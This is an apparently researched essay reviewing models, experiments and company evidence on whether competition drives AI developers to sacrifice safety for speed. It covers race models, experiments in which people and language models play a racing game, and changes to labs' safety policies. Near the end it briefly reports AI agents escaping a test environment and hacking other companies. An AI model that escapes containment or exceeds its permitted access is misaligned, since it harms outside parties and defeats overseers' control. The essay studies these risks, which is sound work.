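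The most doubtful assumption may be the discount rate of 3% a year. A developer that followed the joint optimum would do almost no capability research for years and finish more than four years later than it could have. Few investors would wait that long for a 3% annual return. We can use Gan's results to see what a less patient single developer would do, because its hurdle is its monthly discount rate. At 9% a year, the hurdle is 0.75% a month and the risk is 12%. At 33% a year, the hurdle is 2.75% a month and the risk is 33%. A single developer would need a discount rate of about 100% a year to go as fast as the three racing laboratories.

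If the full-speed risk is 25%, the value of a month at full speed is only 1.7%, so even a much less impatient single developer, with a discount rate of about 20% a year, would go as fast as the racers. Investors in risky young companies often expect returns of that size. Outside pressure could have a similar effect. In the 75% case, if a government or the shareholders would tolerate at most a year's delay, a single developer could get the risk no lower than 47%.

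### Two, three or ten

In the main version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 6% with one laboratory, 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Most of the increase comes from the first rival. These figures assume that each laboratory causes an equal share of a fixed total hazard, so a newcomer lowers every other laboratory's share. When Gan instead gives each laboratory a fixed hazard of its own, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises because there are more of them.

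Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which each firm expects its own AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway.

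The reason is that letting a rival go first would be even worse, which is also why Tan's states deploy at a loss. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A firm with no rivals would not build an AGI if it expected to lose more than it gained.

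The critical number also determines whether it helps to limit firms' resources, such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms that expect to gain from AGI have more reason to protect it, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting everyone.

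*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers, although Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the 2026 model. In the 2025 model, the risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more join. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a disaster. A single developer would take no risk because it would win anyway.

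Suppose a disaster would be ten times as bad for a player as winning would be good, and a player whose technology is 5% stronger than a lone rival's wins 81% of the time. Polborn's equilibrium condition then implies that the lowest risk competitors can sustain is 42% with two players, 38% with five and 34% with ten. (Polborn's shorter formula gives 32% for five and 21% for ten, but it checks only whether a player would gain from a tiny change, and here a player would gain from a larger one.) The risk falls as players are added because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one, while a disaster is just as bad for a player however many others it kills.

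This is a fragile argument for having more developers. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint achieves nothing when the others show none. The player that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. In the example, adding a third player like the first two lowers the risk from 42% to 40%, but adding one that values winning twice as much raises it to 56%.

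The disagreement is mainly about whether the dangers from each developer add up. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the most reckless player, so ten equally reckless players are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard per laboratory, each new laboratory adds another possible source of disaster. Gan's assumption seems better for accidents that arise separately in each company, and Polborn's for a flaw that all advanced systems share once they reach a certain level of capability. In both models, adding a second developer does far more harm than adding any later one.

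### A planner with no rival

Even a developer with no rival and no shareholders might accept a considerable risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) describes a planner who wants the best for everyone and must decide how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner goes ahead. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

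How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth (6 + ln *c*) times consumption. This multiple reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer. The planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction over those years.

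If well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times consumption in Jones's central version. This value reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts under either assumption about well-being, because the expected loss is 12% of consumption and the gain is still 10%.

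Jones says that the 1% and 2% are made up, so the results mainly show how much depends on the value of extra wealth. If well-being has a ceiling, the planner is cautious even about unlimited riches. In a second model, where society takes the whole risk at once, this planner would accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% annual growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Medical progress and extinction both change how long people live, so the benefit of medical progress does not shrink as people get richer.

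Jones's models both omit the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk, which is what makes delay beneficial in Gan's model. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree and set lower limits on acceptable risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly would have stopped it, despite having a wartime rival, if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Polborn, who recounts this, doubts that anyone could have calculated the chance so precisely.

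A private monopolist could be more or less careful than Jones's planner, because it would ignore the deaths of people outside the company and also some of the lives that new medicines saved. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, a monopolist runs some risk before it stops.

### What merging would cost

The main objection to a single developer is that it would have too much power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that the overall effect of merging is very unclear, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad for this reason. The merged project would have no Western competitor, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the US government would probably be closely involved. None of the models above includes the risk of concentrated power. Gan's model treats a monopolist that uses its AI to seize control of a country as having reached the end of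 the takeoff period safely.

Merging might also remove less rivalry than it seems to. Forethought notes that teams within one project can compete, that regulation could slow separate projects without merging them, and that competition sometimes pushes companies toward higher standards. If a merged American project faced a Chinese rival at the same level, two developers would remain, and the risk in Gan's model would be 53%, not 6%. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Forethought adds that the merger could provoke China to try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

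A single developer could also be wrong about its own safety, and it would have no rivals to check it. Rivals help only if they can expose a mistake before it causes a disaster. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing that its system is safe. If one mistake is enough for disaster and nobody can stop a rival's launch, the risk is 49% with three developers and 20% with one. If outsiders can inspect systems and block a launch, several developers could be safer than one, but an independent regulator could also inspect and block a single developer's system. The regulator would need the power to overrule the developer and the expertise to judge a system with nothing comparable to measure it against.

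The concern about power is harder to address with a regulator, because the state itself may gain that power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* instead proposes that if one project gets far ahead, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares, and countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. These conditions would limit what any one government could do with the project, but negotiating them could take years, and a hurried merger would probably go ahead without them.

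Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some merit in an arrangement between these extremes, in which a cautious public project competes with private firms. In their model, the public project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages the firms to be more careful. Because several developers remain, this arrangement avoids the worst concentration of power but keeps some of the race.

Governments may have to deal with a dominant developer even if they never choose to create one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among AI companies but also large economies of scale, which could concentrate the market over time. A company that came to dominate this way would face public conditions on its power only after it had won, if at all.

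## What do people and AI models do when they play a simplified AI race?

In the models so far, each competitor works out its best reply to the others. Real competitors may instead copy whatever seems to have worked for someone else, or react to a rival's last move without calculating much. Researchers have studied this with simulations of imitation, experiments in which people or language models race for a prize, and role-playing exercises in which teams act as governments and AI companies.

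### Strategies that spread by imitation

In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han and three co-authors simulate 100 competitors who race in pairs. A safe competitor needs *W* rounds to finish and pays a small cost in each. An unsafe one skips the cost and moves *s* times as fast. Both earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*, which they split if they tie. A competitor that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is *p*/2.

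Each competitor in the simulation either always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts safe and then repeats its opponent's previous move. Competitors don't plan ahead, but from time to time one compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe competitors each get *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and get *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off safe when 1 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, which means

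*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

The strategy that tends to spread is the one that earns more when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In units of *B*/*W*, a safe competitor gets ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe competitor gets (1 − *p*)*s* against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when ½ is greater than 1.5(1 − *p*)*s*, or

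*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe development is 50% faster, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of disaster if always unsafe | Better for both | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

In the middle row, imitation alone leads the competitors to an outcome worse for all of them. The conditional strategy doesn't prevent this, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and a competitor using that strategy never catches up. With more competitors, the middle row covers a wider range of disaster risks. When five compete in each race, safe behavior spreads only if the chance of disaster is above 94%, since one unsafe competitor is enough to take the prize from four safe ones.

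The first row, where recklessness is good for everyone, depends on how the model values time. Payoffs are per round, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times as large. A one-in-three chance of losing everything is a large risk to take to save a third of the time. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two unsafe competitors would share the same prize as two safe ones but also risk losing it, so safety would be better at any level of danger.

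In a very long race, the final prize hardly matters and competitors care about their income in each round. With the paper's main numbers and no inspections, both competitors are better off playing unsafe if the chance of disaster is below 50%, but the conditional strategy beats constant unsafe play once the chance is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, competitors are therefore more careful than is good for them, and Han and the co-authors conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range. If inspectors catch unsafe play half the time and the offender loses that round's income, the 50% boundary falls to 33% and the 25% boundary falls to 17%.

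This recommendation depends on an odd feature of the equations: a conditional player that meets an unsafe rival bears none of the risk of disaster, even though it soon plays unsafe in nearly every round. If both players lose everything in a disaster, the 25% boundary rises to 50% and there is no longer a range in which the conditional strategy is too careful.

### When a few competitors have most of the connections

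In that simulation, any competitor can meet or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the competitors on networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has four or eight neighbours, the results hardly change. On networks where most competitors have a few links and a few hubs have very many, unsafe play becomes much rarer in short races, including in much of the range where it would otherwise spread against everyone's interest.

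A likely reason is that a hub adds up its earnings from many races, so its neighbours tend to copy it. Neighbours that copy an unsafe hub become unsafe rivals and lower its earnings, while a safe hub ends up among safe rivals and does well. The advantage nearly vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each competitor's earnings by its number of links.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also add a few competitors that always play safe. In short races, putting these in the best-connected positions sharply reduces unsafe play among the rest. In very long races, placing just one (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub is usually enough to make everyone play safe, even when risk-taking would be better for the group. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small, influential minority.

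That advice is less useful for the race to superintelligence, where perhaps half a dozen companies all compete directly and the hubs are the racers. It may better suit the wider industry, where thousands of firms build AI products and watch the market leaders.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people to play a version of this game for money through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

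Each player took the role of a company and raced against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half. If both played safe, each also earned 1 point that round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

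Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what a player can expect, in points, if both players keep to one kind of move throughout:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
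|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, unsafe play is the dominant strategy, and both players do slightly better if both play unsafe than if both play safe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the game is a trust dilemma, in which a player does best by making the same choice as the rival.

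Players who can vary their moves are also tempted to make a single unsafe move, which is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback but raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. Small breaches are also the hardest to resist in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of unsafe moves after the first round was 56% in both groups. They also expected a person's attitude to risk to predict unsafe play. They measured this attitude by having each participant choose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the choice did not predict how the person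 raced.

They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. In this group, 64% of moves were unsafe. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for the players' backgrounds. The groups are also hard to compare because 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, against 23% in the 60% group, and the three groups played on different dates. Raising the danger from 10% to 60% reduced unsafe play by at most about eight percentage points.

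### Did falling behind make people reckless?

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other explanations. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. An unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Some of this may come from differences between pairs. If both people in a pair like to play unsafe, one's unsafe moves will often follow the other's even if neither is reacting. The statistical model that the two researchers registered in advance gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In the main analysis, when a player's own last move was safe, the odds that their next move is unsafe are 80% to 90% higher if the opponent just played unsafe. In the registered model, the odds are only a third higher, and the result narrowly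 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. But after making an unsafe move, players were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, though again not significantly.

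It is hard to tell how being ahead or behind affects risk-taking, because unsafe moves put players ahead. People who like to take risks will tend to lead, so leaders may look more reckless than the rest even if falling behind makes people reckless. An experiment could separate the effect of position from players' general willingness to take risks by giving some players a head start at random.

First moves also predicted later ones. People who opened with an unsafe move had about a third higher odds of playing unsafe afterwards. When the analysis also includes the rest of the race so far, that figure falls to about a quarter and is just short of statistical significance. All the measured factors together explain little of what people did from one round to the next.

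Even so, it is plausible that players respond to their opponent's move, because people in many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also copy what the other player did last. This behavior fits the trust dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma. If people race mainly because their rival does, reassuring them about the rival could slow them down. Warning them about the danger to themselves seems to do less, because the results were identical at 60% and 90%.

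Fernández Domingos and Han also compare the results with an imitation model that adds a fourth strategy, which opens with an unsafe move and then copies the opponent. With strong imitation of successful players, the model predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People's choices were much less extreme. The researchers get a better fit by adding random switches and weakening imitation, so that a competitor has only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more. The better fit mostly reflects noise in people's choices.

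### AI models in the same race

A month later, in August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported how seven language models play this game when each plays against a copy of itself. (Han and Fernández Domingos are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the experiment.) Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

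The models also respond to danger differently. These are the shares of unsafe moves at each maximum risk, with the first round left out for people:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

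Each figure for a model comes from only ten races, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 is the most sensitive to risk. It plays unsafe almost every time when the risk is low and almost never when the risk is high, which is close to what would be best for both players.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is nearly the same as people's, but people respond mainly to the opponent's last move, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly responds to it. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every player's race into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people. All of Claude Opus 5's races and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two of these patterns, both of which begin with two safe moves. Playing against a copy of itself probably narrows a model's range further, because it faces only its own style of play.

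Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had made no difference to their play. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a real competition, where its instructions would be different.

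It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they showed it the arithmetic for each round, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%.

Only the two OpenAI models were also tested in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and the length of the prompt changed too, so even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret.

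GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind. It played unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When its instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues think the order reversed because frequent unsafe play usually puts the model in the lead, an effect that also complicates the human data.

### A danger that the loser escapes

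The main limit of these experiments is that a disaster strikes only a player who took risks. A player who never plays unsafe is safe whatever the rival does, and so is a player who takes risks but loses. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can even score more by losing than by winning. If one player is unsafe throughout a nine-round race and the other starts safe and then copies its rival, the copier finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. The winner's expected score is only 11.8, because it will probably lose everything.

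The experiments test whether people and models cut corners under competitive pressure when the danger is only to themselves. They can't show whether competitors would hold back from a shared disaster, as in a race over a precipice, where a careless competitor takes the careful one over the edge too.

Making the existing disaster hit both players would not fix this. *To regulate or not* includes a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In short races, this moved neither boundary, because a safe player that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. The experiment would have the same problem. At a 60% maximum risk, a safe player facing a constantly unsafe rival expects about 5 points, and sharing the setback would reduce that to about 2. To resemble a precipice, the disaster would have to take away something the players already had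 and valued more than the prize.

It is hard to predict whether people would then play more or less safely. Playing safe would protect them less, so they would have less reason to do it alone. But an unsafe move would also endanger another person, which would deter some people.

### Role-played races

Role-played exercises can include a disaster that affects every team. In one, Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the United States and China and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. If several teams build the most advanced kind of AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending.

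*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own projects. In most games, states competed by backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly, usually after taking control of the companies.

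Many races ended in last-minute negotiations between the two states, which usually failed. When the teams did agree, one of them often broke the agreement, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military force. In one kind of deception, a company signed a treaty against advancing AI without the necessary safety research and then secretly broke it. Sometimes the losing side attacked to stop the winner from using its AI. Teams got the best endings when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll, because the AI might still turn out to be unsafe.

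The games are weak evidence of how real governments and companies would behave. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They designed the rules to make companies race ahead unless governments acted, which partly explains why companies did. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and phrases in the paper such as "most games" are based largely on memory. The players mostly came from groups already interested in AI and its risks, and nobody stood to lose anything real. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and built the exercise mainly for teaching.

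The games are more useful for finding moves that the formal models leave out. The models in the earlier sections don't let a competitor steal the leader's AI, although theft was among the most common events in the games, or let a losing state start a war to stop the race. A player who thinks of such a move shows that it is possible, largely regardless of who wrote the rules. To learn how likely it is, researchers would need to run many games that differed in only one rule, such as whether inspectors could see secret research, and have someone other than the designers record the results.

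## Are companies and states in fact giving up safety for speed?

In the experiments, people had two options, one of them unsafe, and researchers could count how often they chose it. Nobody can count unsafe moves at OpenAI or Anthropic that way. A company might also hurry even if it had no rivals, because its investors want revenue or its founders want to see superintelligence soon. To blame rivalry, we need evidence that a company weakened a precaution, that this saved time or resources, and that the company would have kept the precaution if its rivals had been slower or more careful.

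The last part is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be a record of how long each company tested each model, alongside the dates of its rivals' releases. If tests got shorter whenever a rival was about to launch, but not when a company needed money, rivalry would be the likely cause. Companies rarely publish their testing times, so most of the evidence comes from press reports, company policies and statements by current and former staff.

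### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, while testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had had several months. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

Less testing time doesn't always mean less safety. Automated tests are faster than human ones, and OpenAI's new framework relied on them, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, so each model may be a smaller step from the one before. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A review of a few days would miss a danger like that unless the automated tests already covered it.

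This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI cut a precaution and gained time. The evidence that rivalry caused this is weaker, because it consists of what anonymous insiders believed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

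The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second model may add little to the danger, so a company could weaken its safeguards without raising overall risk much. The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but it still lets the least careful company set the minimum level of protection for everyone else.

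Anthropic changed its promises more openly. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

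Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low. It says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

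Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge is the strongest evidence that rivalry weakens precautions, because the company itself names rivalry as the reason. But the decision weakened a promise and didn't by itself remove any test or safeguard. Earlier versions had also allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic also says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected to face careless rivals, which is how a player in a trust dilemma behaves when it doubts the other side.

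Anthropic's current policy includes promises to delay, but they depend on what the company knows about its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
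| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
| A close competitor has weak protections, or Anthropic can't tell | No commitment to delay |

The bottom row describes the situation that worries people who talk about a race to a precipice. It is probably also the most likely, since strong evidence about a rival's unreleased models and safeguards is hard to get. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

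One provision could eventually supply the missing evidence about motive by putting Anthropic on record as accepting a risk because of its rivals. Anthropic may defend going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to a danger that other developers have already created. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report.

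Not every change that loosened the policy had to do with competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic raised the limit on improvements to a model between full assessments from three months' worth to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, saying the dangers in question didn't call for it. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The approaching launch might explain the timing, but that wouldn't show that competition was the cause, since companies without rivals also launch products.

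### What employees say

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about commercial ambition, and it could apply even to a company with no competitors. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI later that year, blamed competition, warning that even if one company wanted to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously".

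Anthropic has also lost people over safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. Some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. If they are right, Anthropic has increased the pressure on its competitors, even though it was founded to make AI safer.

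Resignations give a one-sided picture, because people who think their employer has struck the right balance don't usually announce it. The July 2026 employee statement is less one-sided, since most of its signatories hadn't resigned. Axios reports that they cite "intense competitive pressure". They know this pressure at first hand, but blaming competitors is also more comfortable than blaming their own managers.

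### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a leading company's speed. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

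METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's improvement of its models (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

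None of this shows that Anthropic gave up safety to go faster. If AI does more of the research, progress can speed up even at a company that skips no tests. But at twice the old pace, a six-week delay for safety holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to. And if a company keeps its testing time the same while its models improve twice as fast, it spends half as long examining each unit of progress. Unless safety research speeds up just as much, precautions can fall behind even though nobody has decided to cut them.

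METR might have been able to measure the trade-off directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A change in that division over time, especially after a rival's advance, would have been much better evidence than any policy document.

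Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to keep back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would hide its methods from competitors whether it wanted to protect its profits or feared making the race faster. Either way, rivalry has reduced what outsiders can check, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

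The acceleration also matters for Anthropic's policy. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In the first, the company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

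Outsiders thought the warning signs had come earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already seemed to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

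The original policy would have required a pause if Anthropic reached a new level without adequate protections. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold triggers an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts its risk report, and a delay only in the situations listed in the table above. The company made its strictest promise conditional about nine months before it announced that it had reached the threshold. This doesn't prove that the change has reduced safety so far, because the old policy wouldn't have required a pause if the protections were adequate.

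### When companies held back

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. By November, it was offering its most capable system in two forms, according to its launch announcement. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access.

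Restrictions like these reduce sales, so they count against the idea that companies release whatever they can as soon as they can. They are weaker evidence against a race to superintelligence, because a company can keep a model from customers while using it internally to build the next one. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Withholding a model may even help a company stay ahead if it keeps rivals from studying it.

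Pausing a training run slows a developer more directly. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI could evidently stop for a time without an agreement. But its own security had just failed, and a developer that can't contain its agents has reason to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing. The pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

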